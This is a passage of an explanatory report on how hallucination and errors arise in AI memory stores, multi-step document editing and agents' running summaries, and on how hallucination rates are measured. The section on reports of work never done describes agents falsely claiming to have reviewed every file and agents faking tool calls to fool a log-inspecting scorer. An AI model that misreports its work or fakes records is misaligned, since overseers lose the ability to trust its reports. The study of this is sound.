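(Zep does not let an outside program list what it stored from a session, so the first two columns are blank.)

Most of the problems start when the system first stores information. Four of the five systems with a storage score missed more than half of the facts. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the missed updates to this, since a system that never stored the user's old job title has nothing to update. Few facts got as far as being updated, so the low rate of wrong updates, about 1% at most, is limited evidence that the systems update accurately. The systems that stored and updated more facts also tended to give better answers, although six systems are too few to establish much about causes.

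Storing more has its own cost. MemOS stored nearly 72,000 memories, almost five times the number of labelled facts. The dialogues also contain traps, in which the assistant mentions something false about the user and the user neither confirms nor denies it. MemOS ignored only 45% of these remarks and stored the rest, while Memobase, which stored very little of anything, ignored 81%. In a longer version of the test, padded with irrelevant dialogue to a million tokens per user, MemOS ignored just 29%. Mem0 had the opposite problem there, and the share of facts it stored fell from 43% to 3%. (Several of HaluMem's creators also developed MemOS, the best scorer.)

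HaluMem tests each stage separately but does not trace a given wrong answer back to its origin. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, did this for another benchmark of long conversations, LoCoMo. They assigned each error to the earliest of three stages at which something had gone wrong:

- **Writing:** the system stored something incomplete, outdated, invented or too general.
- **Retrieval:** the right evidence was in memory, but the system fetched something else.
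- **Composition:** the system fetched the right evidence, but the model combined it wrongly.

When the model gave an answer that the conversation did not contain, 97.7% of the errors began at the writing stage. Of the errors on questions that the conversation did answer, 63.8% began at the retrieval stage. The first figure is high partly because an error counts under writing even if a more careful model could have caught it later.

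Ha and colleagues attribute many of these errors to mixing different kinds of memory. Suppose a system has stored that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, that a friend of the user took it for a headache and felt better, and that the assistant should suggest common painkillers for headaches. If a user with asthma asks about ibuprofen, a search by topic may rank the friend's story above the warning. Such mixing contributed to 55.6% of the wrong answers to answerable questions and 66.6% of the answers to unanswerable ones.

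Their remedy, MemGuard, keeps lasting facts, single events and rules of behaviour in three separate stores, and compares each new entry only with others of the same kind. It links related entries across stores and adjusts how much it fetches from each store for each question. On HaluMem, it stored 90.5% of the facts with an accuracy of 89.5% and applied 70.8% of the updates, well above every other system in the table. However, it answered only 59.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for MemOS. Part of that gap may come from Ha and colleagues' use of GPT-4.1-mini, which is weaker than GPT-4o. They also used a different judge, and when they repeated the test with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, MemGuard's storage accuracy fell to 74.5%, still higher than any other system's but by about half the original margin.

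A cleaner record is also of little use if the system cannot find the right entry in it. On a third benchmark, splitting the memory into three stores lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7%. Accuracy rose to 79.4% only after Ha and colleagues had the system choose among the stores and link entries. Keeping the record cleaner also takes time. MemGuard needs about 18 seconds to write ten entries, compared with about 0.2 seconds for MemOS.

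### Text that changes when it should not

A model asked to change one line of a document may rewrite the whole document, and any other line may change in the process. *TeXFix-Bench* (2026) tests this by having models repair faulty source files so that software can convert them into finished documents. Checking only for successful conversion would miss damage to the text. The typical repair left the text intact, but depending on the model, 13.6% to 18.5% of the repairs that converted successfully had lost or altered a material part of it.

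Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested models on long series of edits. Scoring an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, which takes a lot of work to produce. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, avoids this by using edits that can be undone. For example, the model is asked to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then to merge the files back into one in date order. It receives each instruction in a fresh session, so it can't remember the original. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original document.

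If s is the original document and ŝ is the document after k instructions (k/2 round trips), the reconstruction score is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where sim is a similarity from 0 to 1, reported below as a percentage. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate similarity function for each type of document. For a recipe, the function extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. Standard measures of text similarity, and GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, missed many such differences and accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these scores.

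The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including Python code, accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the task does not need. A full run is ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models.

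| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
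| o3 | 85.2 | 58.1 | 48.2 |
| o1 | 86.4 | 57.6 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.3 | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.1 | 25.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

The three best models lost an average of a quarter of their score, and the average loss across all 19 models was half. A short test would have missed some of the differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two interactions, but Kimi K2.5 finished almost 16 points ahead.

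Results also varied greatly by domain. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain for which most models were ready (17 of 19). The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, caused more damage than local changes.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse, by six points on average. The two newest lost the least, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-5.2 from 66.1 to 63.4. A program can move a table row without retyping it, but most of the models still wrote files out themselves more often than they edited them with code. Using tools also meant processing two to five times as much input. The tool set was basic, so a well-designed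 editing system might do considerably better.

Larger documents and irrelevant material lowered scores further. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

These scores are only a rough guide to errors in maintained state. Because the similarity functions weight some parts of a document more than others, a score of 75 doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the statements are wrong. The benchmark also leaves out edits that only add text, which are common in note-taking. An assistant that appends a line to the planning record is presumably much less likely to introduce errors than one that reorganises the whole record every day.

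The models also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones are probably better. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later. But tests of related skills on somewhat newer models still find unwanted changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measures how much code a model changes beyond what a repair needs, with 0 meaning no unneeded change. GPT-5.5 scored 0.30, down from GPT-5.4's 0.39, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.07, slightly worse than Opus 4.6's 0.06. More explicit instructions lowered GPT-5.5's score to 0.16. In *DocOps* (2026), agents that edited documents, slides and spreadsheets over several steps lost track of page order and hidden sheets, and damaged formulas while completing local edits.

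### Steady loss and sudden damage

Even a small error rate compounds when each step starts from the output of the last. If a model keeps 98.5% of a document's content at each step, 0.985ⁿ of it remains after n steps. After 20 steps this is 73.9%, close to the average score of the three best models in DELEGATE-52. A reviewer checking a single step would probably miss a loss of 1.5%.

The formula fits the average after 20 steps, but it poorly describes what happens to individual documents and fails over longer runs. It predicts that 22% of the content will remain after 100 steps, but GPT-5.4 still scored 58.7 when Laban and colleagues extended some runs to 100 interactions.

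The losses came mostly from rare, severe errors. Laban and colleagues found that round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. At least one drop of this size occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT-5.4's. In other rounds, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly.

Gemini lost 19.1 points on average, and severe failures caused 86% of that loss, or about 16.5 points. These failures occurred in only 38% of the runs, so each affected run lost roughly 43 points to them on average. All other losses averaged fewer than three points over 20 interactions. Gemini's average score of 80.9 therefore combines many documents that stayed nearly intact with a smaller number that were badly damaged.

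A user who checks a model's first round trip and finds it correct has learned little, because only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a severe failure that early. A sudden loss should be easier to detect than a slow one, as long as the system compares the document before and after every edit. Counting the entries would not be enough, because although weaker models mostly deleted content, most of the damage in the best models was to content that remained but had become wrong.

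### Reports of work that was never done

Agents also keep notes about their own work, such as "reviewed all the contracts", and an agent that reads these notes at a later step has little reason to doubt them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested such reports with the benchmark OverclaimBench (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). They gave twelve models collections of files to review, with tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. The files were small enough for every model to read in full, and the researchers told each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

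Smyth and colleagues then compared the report with the log of what the agent had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. More than half of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

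The false reports concealed real omissions. Agents that had read every file missed 32.4% of the defects planted in the files, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but readers could see from their reports that the files needed another check.

When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the models covered more files. But when a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, still omitted this. Delegation also adds a step through which a false report can spread. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

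The test covers only five scenarios, which Smyth and colleagues made demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and would probably be lower for short tasks. But the problem also occurs in ordinary use. In an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions that Smyth and colleagues cite, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

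A likely cause is similar to the incentive to guess. If the program or person that grades a model during training sees only the final report, the model gets the same reward for claiming to have finished as for finishing, with less work. OpenAI gave this explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, and responded by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Smyth and colleagues did not test the explanation, but they note that the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

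Comparing a report with the log of the agent's actions is a good check if the agent cannot alter the log. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident, which the evaluator METR investigated, in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their logs. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### How errors survive

A false claim can stay in an agent's record after new evidence contradicts it. Many agents keep a running summary of their work and rewrite it after every step, using the old summary, the last action and the latest observation, so an error in the old summary is part of the input to the new one. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated science laboratory. The agent wrote in its summary that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that it was in the kitchen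 and that the pot was empty. The agent corrected its location but repeated the claim about the pot through several more updates, although the observations still showed an empty pot. The claim then became vague and disappeared, but the agent never recorded that the pot was empty. The location error also came back after the agent had corrected it.

This is a single run by a small model, and Choi and colleagues picked it afterwards, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Their main experiment compared extra training goals for the model that writes the summary. One goal taught it to be less sensitive to changes in the old summary, which might stop errors from carrying over into the new one. On unfamiliar science tasks, this goal raised the agent's average score from 45.2 to 48.6, while training the summary model to predict rewards raised it to 49.0. Neither result shows that the summaries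 became more accurate, because Choi and colleagues measured only task success. A model that relied less on its old summary might also forget facts it could no longer observe, such as having completed an earlier step.

A false claim can also create records that seem to confirm it. Suppose the conference assistant wrongly concludes from one booking that the venue requires two weeks' notice. From then on it books at least two weeks ahead, and every booking succeeds. If it later deletes the rule but reviews its past bookings for lessons, it may well arrive at the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction, and propose that agents keep records of what they did but discard the rules they derive from those records. Before each task, the agent looks up similar past tasks. If past results suggest that advice would help, it writes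 some for itself and deletes it when the task is over.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science. The agents went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks each, then attempted separate test tasks without updating their memory.

| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
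| Records of past tasks, with rules and summaries | 49.3% |
| Records of past tasks | 53.5% |
| Records of past tasks, with temporary advice | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory was better than none, so the paper's title overstates the result. But adding stored rules to the records lowered success by about four points. In a more direct comparison, agents wrote the same kind of advice, and the only difference was whether they kept it. Discarding it was better in all four settings tested. The largest difference was for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where success was 54.7% when the agent discarded its advice and 26.7% when it kept it, slightly below the 29.3% the same model achieved with no memory.

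These comparisons show that storing rules can be harmful, but they don't establish that errors in stored rules lead to errors in later ones. In a separate test on 30 tasks, Wang and colleagues supplied rules that they knew to be right or wrong. The model succeeded on 40% of the tasks with correct rules, 23% with none and 20% with wrong ones, so in this small sample wrong rules were only slightly worse than no rules. The evidence that errors lead to further errors is only a correlation. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, rules derived from work done under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged. Task difficulty could also explain this pattern, because hard tasks would lower the success rates of both the old rule and the new one.

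Screening the rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 assessed each new rule for an agent that kept rules, success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues added the approved rules to the agent that normally discarded its advice, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Deleting a bad rule later doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the memory still holds records of tasks the agent carried out under that rule, and the agent can derive the same rule from them again.

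## How hallucination is measured

HaluMem and DELEGATE-52 measure errors in memories and documents, but most published hallucination rates come from tests of single answers or short conversations. These rates vary enormously. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) quotes an OpenAI figure of around 1% for GPT-5 models on LongFact, which asks for long factual answers. On the paper's own test, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 64.8%. The models had no web search in either test. Both figures can be right, because the tests use different questions and different rules for what counts as a hallucination.

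### One set of answers, several rates

Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and declines 10. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and declines 50.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong answers per question | wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong share of answers given | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 44% | 20% |
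| Wrong share of questions not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 80% | 17% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | right − wrong | +10 | +30 |

Model A leads only on accuracy. Any of the next three rows could reasonably be called a hallucination rate, and model A's values in those rows range from 40% to 80%.

The 80% is the easiest figure to misread. It measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, so a user can't tell from it how often an answer will be wrong. A third model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong and 2 declined would also score 80%, with a fifth as many errors as model A.

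A hallucination rate also depends on whether the test counts whole answers or individual claims. The software company kluster.ai, in its *LLM Hallucination Detection Leaderboard*, divides the number of hallucinated outputs by the number of prompts, so one false sentence counts against a whole answer. Other tests count individual claims. If 5% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, 64% of its answers with 20 claims will contain at least one error, so its published rate could be either 5% or 64%.

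### Short factual questions

The simplest tests use questions with one short correct answer. A grading program, usually another language model, compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The best-known example is OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, and the comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini above used its 4,326 questions. SimpleQA has since become too easy for models that can search the web. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1%, and because an estimated 3% of the questions are faulty, there is little room for improvement.

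*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program drafted the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

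Models answer from memory, without documents or search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the responses into four groups. When the question is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a response that admits to not knowing counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers in these four groups, the three main measures are

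accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is therefore the measure on which model A scored 80%, with partial answers added to the denominator.

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 have the highest net scores on the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

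| Claude Fable 5.2 setting | Net score | Accuracy | Wrong answers per question | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 67 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Xhigh | 65 | 78% | about 13% | about 59% |
| High | 64 | 77% | about 13% | about 57% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two, with some uncertainty from rounding. At the max setting, the model gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, more than half of the 21% it did not answer correctly.

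Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at high share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Each gave at most about four wrong answers per 100 questions. But neither can have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly, or its net score would have been in the top three.

Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. The net score lets one right answer cancel one wrong answer. Under the 90% confidence target described earlier, a wrong answer costs nine points, and Fable 5.2's answers at the max setting would score about −29 per 100 questions. A model that declined everything would score 0. (Fable 5.2 might have abstained more if the prompt had stated such a penalty.)

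A model that rarely answers can also get a misleadingly high net score. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that declining every question would have earned fourth place among the 36 models they first tested. This problem is worse for the hallucination rate. On an earlier version of the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small knows few of the answers, so it must have declined almost every question.

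Some readers mistake these rates for errors per question. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026), a developer's blog post, quoted rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, and its summary concluded that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more". That follows only if both models got the same number of questions right. If GPT-5.5 had answered 60% correctly and GLM-5.2 30%, they would have given about 34 and 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, a ratio of 1.8.

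Scores on this test have risen quickly. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Claude Fable 5 later led with 43, and Fable 5.2 reached 67 on the harder version. Still, the test covers only what a model can recall in a few words, so it provides no evidence about how well a model reads an email or writes a long report.

### Long answers, checked claim by claim

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. FActScore, from 2023, splits an answer into small facts and checks each one. LongFact, from 2024, came with a checker called SAFE, which uses a language model to search for evidence on each claim. The model writes a query, reads the results, and repeats this for up to five searches before deciding whether the results support the claim.

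SAFE checks claims against only the short extracts that a search engine displays. Fan and colleagues point out that an extract may leave out the table or footnote containing the evidence, so SAFE can reject a true claim. It can also accept a false one if the extract is ambiguous.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model's first answer, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims, which gives the judge something definite to check but also makes the task harder than answering alone.

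For the first three subjects, the judge (GPT-5-mini with a set of search tools) works as follows:

1. It extracts claims that have a citation, and the researchers sample five from each answer.
2. It searches for evidence in up to five rounds, and stops early if it has enough.
3. It opens the full sources, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists with the details given, and whether the source supports the claim.

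A claim that fails either part of the last step counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but said its questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A checker that only confirmed that the paper exists would have passed the claim.

Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge checks them for packages, imports and functions that do not exist. If it finds even one, the whole answer counts as a hallucination. The averages below therefore combine per-claim and per-answer rates.

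| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |

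Web search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, though the model did slightly worse with it on programming. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with web search on legal questions.

Search was much better at preventing invented sources than misdescribed ones. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the remaining problem to PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model may therefore know a paper's title and abstract but have to guess its details.

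Errors also carried over within a conversation, as they do in stored notes. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later answers, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer reappeared. In programming, the rate fell over time, apparently because users' requests became narrower. Extra reasoning had uneven effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every level.

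HalluHard's rule is stricter than a test of truth, because a correct claim with the wrong citation still counts as a hallucination. It is more lenient on uncited claims, which the judge leaves out. The hallucination rate also does not count omissions. Fan and colleagues sample a fixed number of claims so that short answers have no advantage, but a model could still lower its rate by making only safe, general statements.

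### Faithfulness to a supplied document

When the model has a document to work from, the evaluator counts statements that the document does not support. Maynez and colleagues used human annotators for this, but large leaderboards now mostly use automatic checkers. For example, kluster.ai's leaderboard uses a tool called Verify to check for output that contradicts the document, adds to it or strays from it. Vectara, which also runs a public leaderboard, replaced its original test documents with a larger and harder set to keep up with newer models.

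These tests are comparatively easy to judge, because the evidence is all in one place. They also most closely match the work of an assistant that summarises emails into a planning record. But they can't detect an error in the document itself, such as the outdated capacity in the venue's email. They would also pass a summary that left out the hall's capacity, since an omission is not a hallucination.

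Evaluators can avoid the problem of faulty documents by inventing the facts. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on small artificial worlds, so the evaluator knows exactly what is true in them. On the twelve hardest combinations of task and format, GPT-5.5 with reasoning had an average hallucination rate of 17.1%, slightly worse than the older o3's 15.5%. GPT-5.5's rate was 0% on two of the twelve and 37.5% on another, so the average depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator includes. However, an invented world may have little in common with a contract or a medical record.

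### Rates in real use

All the tests so far use questions that an evaluator chose. Measuring hallucination in ordinary use is difficult because most conversations are private and nobody has checked the answers. References in scientific papers are an exception, since anyone can look up whether the cited work exists.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories. It found that non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. A separate study of biomedical papers, by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, found that the rate of fabricated references had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. Fabricated references often appear in review articles, which clinical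 guidelines draw on, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

These counts show that the errors reach published work, but they don't give a hallucination rate for any model, because nobody knows how many references the models wrote or how many false ones the authors removed before publication. The counts also exclude real papers cited for something they don't contain, which was by far the more common failure in HalluHard.

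### Why the newest models rarely invent references

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works cited by its GPT-3.5 version did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026) gave the same prompts to newer models in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. Fabricated citations were rare from GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but some other models still produced them. Turner's commentary on the study, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), describes the best current models as "at or approaching zero".

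Queen and Zou at Stanford retested 50 well-known findings about language models, including this one, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the effect size across release dates. They called a finding expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
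| Expired | 22 (44%) | Fabricated citations, miscounted letters |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Hallucinations in niche subjects, invented software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' preference for their own output |

The near disappearance of invented references is compatible with the high rates on other tests because the tests measure different things. The retest counted works that do not exist. HalluHard's rates for such works were already fairly low with web search, at 6% to 7%, and its high rates came mainly from real sources that did not support the claim. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of about 57% on AA-Omniscience is a share of only the questions that it did not answer correctly.

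Subject matter also accounts for some of the gap. Queen and Zou themselves classed hallucination in niche subjects as weakened, not expired. Fan and colleagues tested this more closely with 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some obscure but real and others invented. Models tended to decline questions about the invented works but guess at questions about the obscure ones. A likely reason is that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess.

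Many published hallucination rates describe old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), which analyzed 1,845 publications that compare language models, found a median gap of 474 days between a model's release and the publication of results about it. HalluHard's paper is recent by that standard, since it appeared in February 2026 and covers models from 2025. The false references in papers from 2025 also came from whatever models authors were using, which may have been older or cheaper than the best available at the time.

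### Errors in the tests themselves

Automatic judges also make mistakes. Fan and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on just over 120 claims from ten answers. The judge agreed 87.9% of the time with the humans' consensus on whether a source supported a claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two humans agreed with each other on 92.5% of the claims, so some were hard to judge.

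A disagreement of 12.1% leaves a wide range of possible true rates. With web search, 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims were judged unsupported. If the judge was wrong on 12.1% of all claims, the true rate could be anywhere from 17.4%, if every mistake was a false alarm, to 41.6%, if every mistake was a missed error. The comparison between models is more reliable, provided the judge makes similar mistakes on each.

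When hallucinations are very rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. If 1% of a model's claims are false, and the judge flags all of those plus 2% of the true ones, the measured rate will be about 3%, and two thirds of the flagged claims will be true.

Judges may also favour some models over others. Judges' preference for their own output is one of the three findings that had grown stronger in Queen and Zou's retest. HalluHard's judge is an OpenAI model, which could have helped GPT-5.2, though Claude Opus 4.5 still came out ahead with web search. A judge has less room for favouritism when it only has to compare a short answer with a reference. Jackson and colleagues chose a Gemini model as their grader because it matched human grading better than the alternatives they tried.

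Reference answers can also be wrong. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so a model with perfect knowledge would score around 97%, and a model that scored higher would probably have learned the test's mistakes. These faults mattered little when models missed half of the questions, but they could account for more than half of the errors made by a model that scores 95.1%.

A model can learn the test if its training data include the questions and their answers, a problem called *contamination*. Artificial Analysis checked for it by comparing models' scores on the questions it has published with their scores on those it keeps private. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991). The average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, whereas contamination would have made it higher. There is no sign of a general problem, though an average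 could hide contamination in one or two models.

The choice of questions probably has the largest effect on reported hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on leading models to make sure the final set was difficult. Half of HalluHard's research questions concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. HalluWorld classed twelve combinations as hard because at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more on them. Selecting hard questions is useful for telling good models apart, but it produces much higher rates than a typical user would encounter.

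Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam instead measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports a top score of 92.4%, by another company's model, in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Requiring a perfect record exposes errors that a single attempt would usually miss. A model that answers an easy question correctly 99.9% of the time still has almost a 10% chance of making at least one error in 100 attempts. An assistant planning a conference may well look up the size of the hall that often.

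## Checking a claim before it is stored

Suppose the conference assistant reads the correspondence and drafts a note: "The hall seats 120, so there is room for the vegetarian buffet the organiser wants." The sentence contains C1, which the venue's email supports, and C4, which is a guess. Accepting the whole sentence would store the guess, and rejecting it would lose the fact. An admission check therefore splits the note into claims, looks for a source passage for each one and tests whether the passage supports it. The check then accepts each claim, marks it as a guess or rejects it.

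### Splitting text without losing qualifiers

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a splitting method called Claimify, in which a language model carries out three steps:

1. **Selection:** it keeps the parts of each sentence that someone could verify, and drops opinions and advice.
2. **Disambiguation:** it uses the context to work out what words like "they" and "next year" refer to. If readers would probably not agree on the meaning, it drops the sentence.
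3. **Decomposition:** it writes out claims that make sense alone, and puts anything it inferred from the context in brackets, as in "John has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The brackets help a later checker because inferred text is less reliable than text the source states outright.

A splitter can fail by adding information or leaving it out. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three earlier methods on 396 long chatbot answers, using GPT-4o to do the splitting for all four.

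| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore was as faithful as Claimify but missed almost half of the details. DnD captured the most details, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text.

Lost qualifiers are harder to detect. In one example, John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations, and a splitter extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might then find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was right. To measure how often missing context changes the verdict, Metropolitansky and Larson rewrote each claim with as much context as possible and checked both versions against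 web searches. The verdict changed for about 12% of Claimify's claims, and slightly more often for the other methods.

When a claim includes all its qualifiers, one wrong detail means rejecting the whole claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores the core statement and its qualifiers separately. From "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", it extracts the population as the core and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the checker can reject the year and keep the rest.

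Splitting a claim into parts is not always worthwhile. In TriQua's tests, a model given short claims along with the evidence judged them slightly better whole than in parts. Its combined score for precision and recall was 86.2 with whole claims and 85.9 with split ones, while a smaller model scored 87.6 and 83.5. Splitting was too strict because one rejected part failed the whole claim. For a planning record, it makes sense to separate C1 from C4, which have different sources, but to leave a short claim like C1 whole.

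### Testing a claim against its source

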